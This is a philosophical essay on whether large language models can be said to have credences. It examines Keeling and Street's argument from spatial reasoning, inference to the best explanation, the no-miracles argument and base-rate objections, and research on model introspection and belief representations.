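# Inference to the best explanation and the attribution of credences to large language models

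## What would it mean for a language model to have a credence?

A credence is a degree of belief, or how confident someone is that something is true. Philosophers usually measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers who test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write as though the models had credences too. They report that a model is 75% confident of an answer, or that two models with the same exam score differ in how sure they are. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, asked whether such statements could be literally true. One argument that they could be is that internal degrees of belief best explain what the models can do. Judging that argument requires knowing roughly how the models work, what a credence is supposed to be, and when a good explanation is a reason to believe something.

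### How a language model works

A language model takes in text and outputs probabilities. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. Tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The lists then pass through the many layers of a network called a transformer, and each layer adjusts a token's numbers based on the tokens around it. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, this process allows the model to connect "it" with "class" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

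After the last layer, the network has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities of coming next. If token k has the score x_k and there are N tokens, then

p_k = e^(x_k) / (e^(x_1) + e^(x_2) + … + e^(x_N)).

With a vocabulary of only three tokens, scores of 3, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. To write text, the program picks a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Asked "Who directed Fight Club?", a model might produce "David" and then "Fincher". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "David" had a probability of 0.9 and "Fincher" after it 0.99, the answer had a probability of about 0.89.

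The network's output depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that can run to hundreds of billions. Pretraining sets them. The network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text and code, much of it from the internet, and a penalty is calculated for each prediction. The penalty is larger when the network gave the true next token a lower probability. It is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. After training on trillions of words, the model gives probabilities that come close to the actual frequencies of tokens in text of that kind.

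After pretraining, a model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further. They train it on examples of good responses and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people's rankings of responses or, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, from checking whether the final answer is right. Next-token prediction on human text is therefore only part of a current model's training.

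Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because pretraining rewards predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all a model does. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and it produced animals with eyes and memories. Similarly, knowing that developers trained a model to predict tokens doesn't tell us what the model learned in order to predict them.

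### What a credence is

Someone who looks at a grey sky and thinks that rain is more likely than not, though far from certain, might have a credence of 0.7 that it will rain today. Her credence is in a proposition, which is what a sentence says and can be true or false. "It will rain today" and "There'll be rain today" express the same proposition. Her credence also combines with what she wants to guide what she does. Suppose that carrying an umbrella has a disutility of 1 for her and getting soaked has a disutility of 5. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected disutility of 5 times her credence in rain, so she should take it whenever that credence is above 1/5. She takes it at 0.7 and leaves it at 0.1. She also takes it at 0.3, even though she does not believe that it will rain, and plain belief and disbelief are too coarse to explain this sort of behaviour.

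A person can have a credence without having any number in mind. Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, points out that the scale from 0 to 1 is a convention and that 0 to 100 would work equally well. The numbers measure comparative confidence, which shows up in bets and other choices. Ordinary talk of confidence may not match this technical notion exactly. Goodman, in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities*, imagines a coach who thinks that Petra will win a race. We can ask how likely the coach thinks it is that Quinn will win, but it sounds odd to ask how confident the coach is that Quinn will win. Goodman acknowledges that academics commonly use the two phrases interchangeably, and people who write about language models do the same.

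Mentalists and behaviourists have a deeper disagreement about what the number describes. Mentalists think a credence is a real internal state that helps to cause behaviour, while behaviourists think it is only a number that an observer can derive from consistent choices.

The statistician Leonard Savage worked out the derivation, starting from an agent's preferences between acts, where an act settles what will happen to the agent in each possible state of the world. Taking the umbrella keeps the woman dry but encumbered whatever the weather, while leaving it means she is unencumbered but gets wet if it rains. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility, relative to exactly one set of credences. (The utilities are unique only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, like temperatures.) One condition is that an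 agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A simplified version shows how choices can yield a number. The woman is offered a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if a ball drawn blindly from an urn of 100 is red. If she is indifferent when exactly 70 of the balls are red, her credence in rain is 0.7. On the behaviourist reading, the claim about her credence is only a claim about choices like these.

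Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mentalist side. They compare beliefs and preferences to electrons, which nobody sees directly and which physicists accept because their best theories need them. They use a puzzle from the economist Amartya Sen to show that the dispute has practical consequences. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the same guest takes the small one. The guest may have complicated preferences about apples in company, or may simply be following a rule of politeness against taking the biggest. Both accounts fit the choices, but a mentalist thinks that one may be right and the other wrong, and will look for evidence beyond the choices, for instance by asking the guest.

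Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean the mentalist kind, and they give two reasons. First, researchers support these attributions by citing the confidence that a model reports and how often it repeats an answer. If they meant the behaviourist kind, they would cite records of consistent choice instead. Second, researchers say they want to know a model's confidence because it gives insight into how the model processes a question, which a number that merely summarised choices and caused nothing could not do.

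The argument from what researchers want is the better of these. Dietrich and List stress that what a term means can differ from the evidence used to apply it. For example, an economist may look only at choices and still use "preference" to mean something in a person's head. So the kind of evidence researchers collect cannot settle what they mean by "confidence". Their aims are a safer guide, and Keeling and Street have further evidence about those. Some researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty. They worry that a model's percentages might be well calibrated (claims given 80% are true 80% of the time) only because the model imitates a well-calibrated person. That worry makes little sense unless the model could have an internal confidence that its percentages do not reflect.

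### The same state in a brain and a computer

Human credences depend on brains, and a language model has no brain. Yet researchers who attribute credences to models seem to mean the same kind of state that humans have. Keeling and Street quote one group that compares two models with equal scores to two students who pick the same exam answer with different degrees of certainty. On the mentalist reading, credences must therefore be multiply realisable, meaning that the same kind of mental state can exist in different kinds of physical material. If a credence were by definition a pattern of firing neurons, no experiment could find one in a language model.

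Functionalism allows for multiple realisability, meaning that physically different systems can have the same type of mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines a mental state's type by the role the state plays in the system it belongs to, whatever its internal constitution. In the entry's example, if a certain kind of nerve activity plays the role of pain in humans and a state of silicon plays it in an imaginary Martian, both humans and the Martian can be in pain.

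The role of a credence is, roughly, to rise and fall with the evidence for a proposition and to combine with aims to produce action. Dietrich and List describe a cat that comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. The explanation is that the cat believes there is food in the kitchen and wants to eat. We can use this explanation to predict, without mentioning neurons, that the cat would go to the living room if it had signs that the food would be there. Explanations at that level might in principle apply to a computer too. To extend them to computers, Keeling and Street add the assumption that the functional states in question are computational, so that running the right computation would be enough to have them.

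One can accept functionalism about credences and reject it about consciousness, so a model could have credences without feeling sure of anything. On a functionalist view, whether a model has credences depends on how it works, so evidence can bear on the question. Functionalism alone gives no reason to think that any existing model has credences.

### How researchers put a number on a model's confidence

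Keeling and Street sort the usual techniques into three groups. They illustrate each with the proposition that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

- Researchers can ask the model. They prompt it with "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", it outputs "75%", and they record a credence of 0.75.
- They can sample repeated answers. If they ask who directed the film 100 times and 95 answers name Fincher, they record about 0.95; if 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, they record about 0.40.
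- They can read the token probabilities. They give the model the statement "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and, if the token "True" has a probability of 0.75, they record 0.75.

Each technique yields a number between 0 and 1, which may or may not be a credence. Keeling and Street separate the question of whether it is one from whether models have credences at all, since a model might have credences that all of these techniques measure incorrectly.

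### Inference to the best explanation

If the measured numbers cannot be taken at face value, the case for credences has to come from somewhere else. The argument from capabilities has a form that philosophers call inference to the best explanation. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* gives it in three lines, which in slightly different words are:

1. E is the evidence.
2. Hypothesis H explains E better than any other hypothesis does.
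3. Therefore, H is true.

People reason like this all the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), someone comes into the kitchen one morning and finds a plate, a cup, breadcrumbs, butter, jam, sugar and an empty milk carton on the table. They naturally conclude that a housemate had a midnight snack and was too tired to clear up. The scene is also consistent with a burglar stopping for a bite, or a housemate arranging the table to fool the others, but these are worse explanations.

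Several marks of a good explanation help show why a housemate's snack explains the crumbs better than the alternatives do. A good explanation should fit the evidence, and a housemate who only came down for a glass of water would not have left crumbs. It should have scope, accounting for the plate, the jam and perhaps the light left on in the hall. It should be simple, and the burglar story requires a break-in as well as a snack. It should be informative, since "somebody did something in the kitchen" is compatible with every item on the table but explains hardly any of them. It should also agree with what we already know, such as that housemates get hungry at night and that the front door is still locked.

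Philosophers have no agreed way to weigh these marks when they conflict, and they dispute whether all of them make a hypothesis more probable. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* discusses a missing phone that either Jake or Barbara must have stolen. Suppose the owner knows only that men steal phones ten times as often as women. The owner's credence that Jake did it should be 10/11, or about 0.91. Now suppose instead that men and women steal phones equally often, but the owner learns of emailed pictures that prove Jake's part in a crime and so give him a motive. This raises the credence in his guilt to the same 0.91. Jake's guilt helps us understand why the phone went missing only in the second case, where he has a motive. The paper concludes that an explanation can merit belief in ways that its probability does not capture. Philosophers who think explanatory merit matters only through its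 effect on probability would disagree.

The inference is also fallible. New evidence can overturn it, as a broken window would in the kitchen. And we can compare only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of, so the best of them may be, in the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's phrase, "the best of a bad lot". Many defenders of the inference therefore conclude only that the best explanation is probably or approximately true.

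For language models, E is a capability, such as navigating an environment described in text, and H is the hypothesis that internal degrees of confidence guide the models' outputs. Keeling and Street propose the rival hypothesis that the models have learned statistical patterns in language that are enough for the task.

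## How does the argument from spatial reasoning to credences work?

Before turning to capabilities, Keeling and Street consider a more direct argument. Language models often report how confident they are. When a person does this, we usually take it as evidence that she is roughly that confident, so perhaps we should treat a model's reports the same way.

### Why Keeling and Street set aside models' own reports

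However, a model trained to imitate human language might produce phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" and "about 80%" whether or not it had any credences. Keeling and Street call this a debunking explanation, which is an account of a report's origin that removes our usual reason to trust the report. Similarly, a doll that plays a recording of "I'm tired" gives us no evidence that it is tired, because it would play the recording either way.

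They don't dismiss the reports altogether. They cite Perez and Long (2023), who argued in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* that models' self-reports at the time were spurious for many reasons, but hoped that training could make models better at introspection. Researchers could then check whether the reports were consistent and matched what was going on inside the model.

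Results since then have been mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activity and tested whether the model reported it. Models could report the concept accurately but did not do so consistently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' judgments about which sentences were grammatical tracked their own token probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

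Even a report that draws on an internal state may reflect the state just after the question was asked, rather than the state before it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9. Martorell and Bianchi also measured these states with probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. Where a rating and a probe were reliably related, the probe's reading before the question explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, while the reading just after it explained about 14%. Asking any question shifted the readings, even one about the length of the model's last response. Confidence may not behave like happiness, and the largest of these models had only 27 billion parameters, but the result is a reason to be careful with a percentage that a model gives only because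 it was asked.

### The argument and its premises

Capabilities look like better evidence than statements of confidence, because it is easier to see how a model could produce the words "I'm 80% sure" by imitation than how it could find its way around an unfamiliar place by imitation. Keeling and Street take their example from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Bubeck and colleagues about early experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4. As Keeling and Street describe it, the model navigated a simulated environment with text commands such as "move left" and "move right", then used the text feedback to describe the environment's spatial features in detail.

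Researchers have since given newer models harder tests. In one, from *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro explored three connected rooms through text and then averaged 81.5% on questions about their layout, compared with 86.7% for three human participants.

Keeling and Street's argument can be set out as follows:

1. Language models can navigate a simulated environment through text and then describe its layout.
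2. The best explanation of this ability is that the models have internal states corresponding to degrees of confidence about the environment.
3. If a hypothesis best explains the evidence, we have good reason to believe it.
4. Therefore, we have good reason to believe that language models have credences.

Keeling and Street do not state premise 3, but they say the argument closely parallels the no-miracles argument. According to that argument, the predictive success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true.

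The argument would give us reason to think that models have some credences, most directly credences about the simulated environment. It would not show that a model has a credence about who directed *Fight Club*.

### The objection and the verdict

Keeling and Street think this argument is "too quick" and object to premise 2. Credences could explain a model's spatial reasoning, but learned statistical patterns in language might be enough to explain it. In one of their examples of next-token prediction, a model has to complete "A is behind B, so B is in front of". If it has learned how sentences about one thing being behind another tend to continue, it can fill in "A" without working out where anything is. Perhaps enough patterns of this sort would also let a model navigate a simulated building.

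They cite a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, which describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how words combined in its training data. They use it to argue that someone who favours credences needs further argument before calling them the best explanation. They do not argue that models navigate by stitching words together, or that this is a simpler explanation than credences. It is a further question how much a model would have to learn to register the relevant patterns. Both later co-authored Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), *Deflating Deflationism*, which discusses debunking arguments more generally.

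They do not make entirely clear how strong they think the objection is. They first say it is a stretch to call credences "the best or even a plausible explanation" of abilities like spatial reasoning, but two paragraphs later they call credences "at best a plausible explanation". In between, they discuss experiments in which probes used a model's internal activity to predict whether statements were true. They take these as some evidence for credences, but point out that the states involved might not be beliefs and might not come in degrees. Perhaps they think spatial reasoning makes credences plausible only when combined with the probe results. Overall, they consider it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive.

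If models have no credences, all existing attributions of credences to them are mistaken. Saying that a model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club* presupposes that it has some degree of confidence. If it has none, changing the figure to 60% would not correct the mistake. Well-calibrated percentages could still help people decide when to rely on a model, but a developer could not train a model to be honest about its confidence if it had none.

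### Four conclusions of increasing strength

The argument goes straight from an ability to degrees of belief. There are weaker conclusions that someone might draw when a model describes a layout correctly:

1. The model carries information about the layout.
2. The model represents the layout.
3. The model believes that the layout is a certain way.
4. The model has degrees of belief about the layout.

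It takes very little to carry information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information, which is

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose an exit is equally likely to be on the left or the right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If some state inside the model matches the exit's side three times out of four, about 0.81 bits remain, so the state carries about 0.19 bits of information about the exit. A bare copy of the directions in the network would carry all the information they contain. A model could hardly describe a layout correctly without carrying information about it.

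Representing the layout takes more. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient, though perhaps not all necessary, for a state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a driver who navigates by the map does nothing related to ink, so in that use it represents the streets and not the ink. The behaviour is robust because the map helps the driver get between any two points in the city, whereas a memorised route would work for only one trip. Yetman takes no position on whether a language model's representations are beliefs.

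There is a reason to keep representation and belief apart. Someone who reads a novel may be able to draw a floor plan of the house in it, and she does not believe that the house exists. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest that a model has something like a belief if it internally marks a sentence as true and uses the mark to work out what to output. They propose four requirements, which a model can meet to a greater or lesser extent:

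- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the marks fit together, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same mark as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity:** the model marks truth in the same way across subjects, whether the sentence is about rooms or about numbers.
- **Use:** the marks guide the model's output in the way that beliefs should.

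To have degrees of belief, the model would need a quantity for each proposition, not just a mark of true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein think these quantities should roughly obey the rules of probability. For instance, a model with a credence of 0.7 that the exit is on the left should have a credence of about 0.3 that it isn't.

### Exact and uncertain directions

A model has no use for degrees of belief in some spatial tasks. Suppose someone playing a text game reads that the kitchen is north of the hall, the library is east of the kitchen and the study is south of the library. All the rooms are the same size and fit on a square grid. If the hall is at (0, 0), then the kitchen is at (0, 1), the library at (1, 1) and the study at (1, 0). The study must be directly east of the hall, although the player never read this. The player can use these coordinates to plan routes and describe the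 building. A short computer program could do the same without using any number as a degree of confidence.

If a language model succeeds at this task, the credence hypothesis is that internal degrees of belief guide its outputs. The state-tracking hypothesis is that it succeeds because it internally represents the building, with or without degrees of confidence. Imagine one model that has only the coordinates, and another that also has a credence of 0.99 in each room's position. They would choose the same routes and give the same descriptions. Let C be the credence hypothesis, D the version of the state-tracking hypothesis without degrees of confidence, and E the model's success. By Bayes' theorem,

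P(C|E) / P(D|E) = [P(E|C) / P(E|D)] × [P(C) / P(D)].

When C and D make success equally likely, the first fraction on the right is 1, so someone who considered D three times as probable as C before the test should still do so afterwards. Explanatory merit doesn't decide between them either, since credences that are all close to 0 or 1 explain nothing here that the coordinates don't already explain. Keeling and Street mention no unreliable or ambiguous feedback in the GPT-4 experiment, so, as they describe it, success there doesn't decide between C and D either.

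A definite map can have blanks in it, so an explorer can lack information about unseen places without assigning credences to what is there. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, tested nine models on a grid of 19 by 21 squares, with question marks on the unseen ones. The prompt always showed the model's position and the goal, and each move revealed the squares nearby. Models built for step-by-step reasoning reliably reached the goal. An ordinary route-planning program could also do so by treating unseen squares as open and replanning whenever it met a wall. It would only need to record each square as open, blocked or unknown.

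The player might instead read that the key is probably in the left room and otherwise in the right one. A map that definitely places the key on the left gives her no reason to try the right room if the left one is empty, and a map that only lists both rooms as possible gives her no reason to start on the left. She needs a graded representation of where the key is, or at least a ranking of the two rooms.

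Sometimes a ranking is not enough to decide where to search first. Suppose that the left room takes 10 minutes to search and the right room takes 2, and that her credence that the key is on the left is p. She can expect to spend 10 + 2(1 − p) minutes if she starts on the left and 2 + 10p minutes if she starts on the right, so starting on the left is quicker only when p is above 5/6. Although she thinks that the key is probably on the left whether her credence is 0.7 or 0.9, she should start on the right in the first case (9 minutes against 10.6) and on the left in the second (10.2 against 11).

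If a model goes left once after reading "probably in the left room", that is weak evidence that it has a credence, since it may only have learned that people look where things probably are. The evidence would be stronger if its choices shifted correctly as the probabilities and search times changed. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, look for a single degree of belief behind a model's varied answers, and find it useful to describe highly capable models this way.

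Philosophers also disagree about whether the degree in a credence belongs to the attitude or to its content. On the traditional view it belongs to the attitude, so a high and a low credence that the key is on the left have the same content. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, put it in the content. They hold that a high credence that the key is on the left is a belief that this is highly probable, where the probability depends on evidence. Schwarz objects that someone could be confident of a claim, and bet on it, while judging that the evidence makes it improbable. If so, a model could store the information that the key is probably on the left without having a high credence that it is there. On either view, a map that only places the key on the left leaves out the degree.

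Few spatial tests require anything so fine-grained. Zhang and colleagues do score models on uncertainty, by showing them a set of points and asking which ones lie in areas they have not yet observed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.2% on the text version, but a model could get full marks without treating any point as more likely than another.

Miura (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, comes closer, with a task in which searching the most likely places first shortens the search. Two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, each generated hundreds of room layouts. Miura used these to estimate where in a room an object would be, then calculated how much of a real room a search would cover before finding it. Estimates from real rooms reduced searching compared with treating every position as equally likely. Qwen's layouts achieved 14% to 32% of that reduction,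 and Gemma's achieved 10% to 23%. Both did better when Miura smoothed the estimates, though still worse than real rooms. However, the graded estimates came from Miura's tally of many layouts, which can be graded even if the model placed every bed and chair without any degree of confidence about where it belonged.

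## Does the no-miracles argument for scientific realism lend it support?

Keeling and Street call the argument from spatial reasoning a close parallel to the no-miracles argument for scientific realism. Scientific realism is the view that our best scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. If the two arguments have the same form, people who accept the no-miracles argument have some reason to accept the one about language models, and objections to the no-miracles argument may apply to both.

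### Putnam's argument and its counterpart

Hilary Putnam put the argument forward in 1975, claiming that only realism avoids making the success of science a miracle. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender (2004) give an example of such success. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, predicts an electron's magnetic moment to better than one part in a billion. It would be an astonishing coincidence if a theory that predicts this so accurately were badly wrong about electrons. Realists conclude that the theory is probably at least approximately true, and therefore that electrons exist and behave roughly as it describes.

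The argument about language models seems to match this part by part:

| | Scientific theories | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What succeeds | A theory's predictions | A model's navigation and its description of the layout |
| What nobody observes | Electrons and other things the theory describes | Degrees of confidence inside the model |
| What would be the miracle | Such accurate predictions from a theory that was badly wrong | Such good navigation from a model with no degrees of confidence |

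Keeling and Street do not say that navigation without credences would be a miracle, and their own objection suggests how it could happen. But the argument about models is as strong as the one about science only if something like the last row is true.

### Whose success needs explaining?

The two cases in the first row differ in what succeeds. In science, a theory succeeds, and realists explain its success by saying that it is approximately true. A language model is not a theory about its own credences. It can find its way around a building without producing any statements about confidence, so the truth of such statements can't explain its success.

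We could restore the parallel by treating the researchers' claim that models have credences as the theory. Its successes would be correct predictions about what models do, such as which of two rooms a model will search first for a key. If many such predictions came true, and we would not have expected them to if models had no credences, we would have an argument for credences of the same form as Putnam's.

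The navigation that Keeling and Street discuss is a different sort of evidence. Researchers saw the ability, and credences are a proposed explanation of it. Nobody predicted it from the claim that GPT-4 had credences. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, reports that realists typically have in mind the prediction of new phenomena, not the ability to accommodate known ones.

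Alternatively, we could treat whatever the model has learned about the building as the theory. Its descriptions would then be right because its picture of the building is approximately accurate. This matches Putnam's argument more closely, but it supports the state-tracking hypothesis, because the picture's accuracy explains why the descriptions are right, and a picture can be accurate without any degrees of confidence attached to it.

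Perhaps the argument doesn't need Putnam's. Magnus and Callender distinguish wholesale arguments, which cover most of what mature science describes, from retail arguments about particular things such as neutrinos. The case for atoms was a retail argument that rested on Einstein and Smoluchowski's theory of Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid, and on Perrin's experiments of 1908. It didn't need the premise that successful theories are usually true. The argument from spatial reasoning also looks like a retail argument, since it goes from one ability to one kind of internal state.

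In that case, scientific realism could at most lend some support to the general principle that we have good reason to believe the best explanation. Even this is doubtful, because the no-miracles argument is usually itself an inference to the best explanation, and critics complain that using one to defend the method is circular. *An Inductive No-Miracles Argument* (Golemon 2026) defends a version without explanatory premises, but that version would not support the principle either. In any case, Keeling and Street do not object to the principle. They doubt that credences are the best explanation of what models can do, and the success of physics has no bearing on that.

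### The base-rate objection

There is also a well-known objection that the no-miracles argument commits the base-rate fallacy. The philosopher Colin Howson raised it in 2000 and again in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* (2013). The fallacy is to ignore the base rate, which is how common a property is in a population before we consider the particular evidence.

Magnus and Callender illustrate the fallacy with a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A test always detects the disease, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people tested, about 51 will test positive, and only 1 of those will have the disease. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of having the disease, although it is tempting to say 95%.

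For a scientific theory, let T be the claim that it is approximately true and S the claim that it is successful. Bayes' theorem gives

P(T|S) = P(S|T)P(T) / [P(S|T)P(T) + P(S|not-T)P(not-T)].

Suppose a true theory would succeed with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1. If a theory had a probability of 0.5 before anyone tested it, success raises that to 0.9, but if it started at 0.01, success raises it only to about 0.08. With these figures, a successful theory is more likely true than false only if it started above 0.1.

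The realist cannot assume a higher starting point, because the anti-realist disputes it. Magnus and Callender argue that if we had an independent way to find out how many of our theories are true, we would not need the no-miracles argument, and that without one, the argument depends on an assumption anti-realists reject.

Stathis Psillos, a defender of realism, argued that we can ignore a low base rate of truth because only truth explains success. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, replies that having a disease explains a positive test and being healthy does not, but no good epidemiologist would conclude that everyone who tests positive is ill. I think this reply also works against the argument about language models.

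Even if credences were the only good explanation of a model's success, we would still need some idea of how likely the model was to have them before we considered that success.

The 0.1 probability that a false theory succeeds is also open to dispute. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed successful theories whose central entities do not exist, such as the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. He guessed that there were six of these for every successful theory whose entities do exist. But even that ratio would not show that false theories often succeed. If only about 2% of past theories were true, then with the same figures of 0.9 and 0.1, six out of seven successful theories would be false. Magnus and Callender point out that Laudan's argument also neglects the base rate.

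### Estimating the base rate from successes

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied to Howson in 2018 that the base rate need not be a guess. As Nyström explains, they start from how often theories in a field succeed, and not from one theory that has already succeeded. Successes come from true theories and from false ones, so

P(S) = P(S|T)P(T) + P(S|not-T)[1 − P(T)].

Rearranging this gives the base rate:

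P(T) = [P(S) − P(S|not-T)] / [P(S|T) − P(S|not-T)].

Suppose that 30% of the theories in a field succeed, and keep the figures of 0.9 and 0.1. The base rate of true theories is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. When a new theory from the field succeeds, Bayes' theorem raises its probability of being true from 0.25 to 0.75. So the realist can reach a fairly strong conclusion even if most theories fail.

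The success rate of a real field is harder to find out. Magnus and Callender think we could never count or fairly sample all the theories scientists have considered. We could count only the theories scientists now accept, but they accepted them largely because the theories were successful, so nearly all would be successful whether or not they were true. Dyck adds that the choice of population affects the other figures. A false theory picked at random would hardly ever succeed, but scientists reject the obviously bad ones before testing, so the false theories they do test may succeed quite often.

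Nyström is more optimistic, arguing that a rough range for the success rate may be enough, and that we can treat a new theory as a random pick from its field unless we know something that sets it apart. Nyström thinks the sceptic has to identify this difference.

Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects to the assumption that theories are picked at random. Nyström reads her as replying that the success of science as a whole is evidence that scientists' methods favour approximately true theories. Nyström agrees with critics that this isn't enough, since methods could favour true theories and still leave them rare. For example, making true theories ten times as common would raise a base rate of 0.001 only to 0.01. Devitt (2019), in *The "No-Miracles Argument" Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, replies that realists were only ever defending a restricted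 group of current theories. This helps if we have reason, apart from the success of those theories, to think that truth is common among them.

### The same sums for credences

We can do the same calculation for language models, although the figures here are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Suppose that a model with credences would succeed at a spatial task with probability 0.9. A model that stored only coordinates might also do well, so let us say that one without credences would succeed with probability 0.6. If our initial probability that the model has credences is 0.25, its success raises this to

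(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75) = 0.33.

The same prior probability of 0.25 rose to 0.75 in the scientific case. The difference comes entirely from how probable we think success would be if the hypothesis were false.

Estimating the base rate from successes also becomes less reliable. If models succeed 65% of the time, the implied base rate of credences is (0.65 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6), or about 0.17. If they succeed 80% of the time, it is about 0.67. A slightly easier set of questions could raise the success rate that much. With the scientific figures, the same 15-percentage-point change would change the estimate by only about 0.19. If models with and without credences would do equally well, as they might with exact directions, we can't use the success rate to estimate how many have credences.

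These sums also assume that we know which population to count. Suppose we count language models. Many of them have similar architectures and learn from similar text, so nearly all of them may have credences, or nearly none. If either all of them have credences or none do, 80 successes in 100 independent tests would be about 110 times as likely if all did as if none did. But 65 successes would be overwhelming evidence that none did, whereas in a mixed population that result suggested that about one in six did.

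We could instead count everything that can find its way around a building. That includes people, who have credences, and simple route-planning programs, which have none. A language model resembles each in some ways, so it is hard to see why we should treat it as a random pick from either group or from a mixture of the two.

Particle physicists face a similar problem and can often solve it. Magnus and Callender describe the discovery of the W particle, which carries the weak nuclear force. Physicists needed to know how often other events would look like the particle, and they could estimate this from independently tested theories. Researchers could likewise give spatial tasks to programs known to have no degrees of confidence and see how often they succeed. This would not establish how often a language model without credences would succeed, since it might work quite differently, but it would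 show which tasks are too easy to be good evidence.

### Selection and training

Bas van Fraassen, who argues against scientific realism, thinks the success of science can be explained without realism or a miracle. He argues that scientists discard theories that fail, so the surviving theories are successful. Language models go through something similar, since training penalises bad predictions and developers are unlikely to release a model that performs badly. One might say it is unsurprising that the models we have can navigate, because training and selection have removed the ones that couldn't.

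The philosopher Jarrett Leplin answered van Fraassen with an analogy to Wimbledon. It is unsurprising that the finalists are great players, since they had to win many matches to get there. But the tournament does not explain what makes a particular finalist great. Qualities such as her serve, fitness and composure explain that, and they also got her through the tournament.

Similarly, training explains why there are models that can navigate, but we can still ask how a particular model navigates. However, Leplin's point doesn't favour credences over other answers. Training would keep coordinates, verbal patterns or credences if they lowered the penalty, just as players with very different styles can reach a final.

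Selection can also make a success weaker evidence. If researchers tried a model on 100 tasks and it had a 5% chance of succeeding at each by luck, they should expect about five successes. Anyone who saw only those five might think they needed a special explanation. A demonstration is better evidence when we know how many others the researchers tried.

### From AlphaFold 2 to quasi-representations

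Some philosophers have applied no-miracles reasoning directly to AI. In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2026) revise an argument they first made in 2024 about systems such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold 2's median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, while the runner-up's was 2.8.

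The 2024 argument has the same form as the frequency-based argument about science, with accurate representation in place of approximate truth:

1. An AI system that accurately represents its target is likely to succeed.
2. A system that does not is unlikely to succeed.
3. Therefore, given a suitable rate of success among such systems, a successful one probably represents its target accurately.

They replace truth with accuracy because a network need not contain any sentences that could be true. A map can be accurate without being a sentence, and so can whatever AlphaFold 2 has learned about proteins. The system forms an early hypothesis about a protein's structure and then refines it. If its hypotheses regularly broke the rules of geometry, it would be far less likely to get the structure right. They also point out that AlphaFold 2 would predict just as well if it had come into existence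 fully formed, so its training can't explain how it works now.

They claim only that this argument is as good as the corresponding argument about science, not that it is sound. The abstract of a talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, mentions two doubts about this comparison and introduces a new concept, the quasi-representation, in response.

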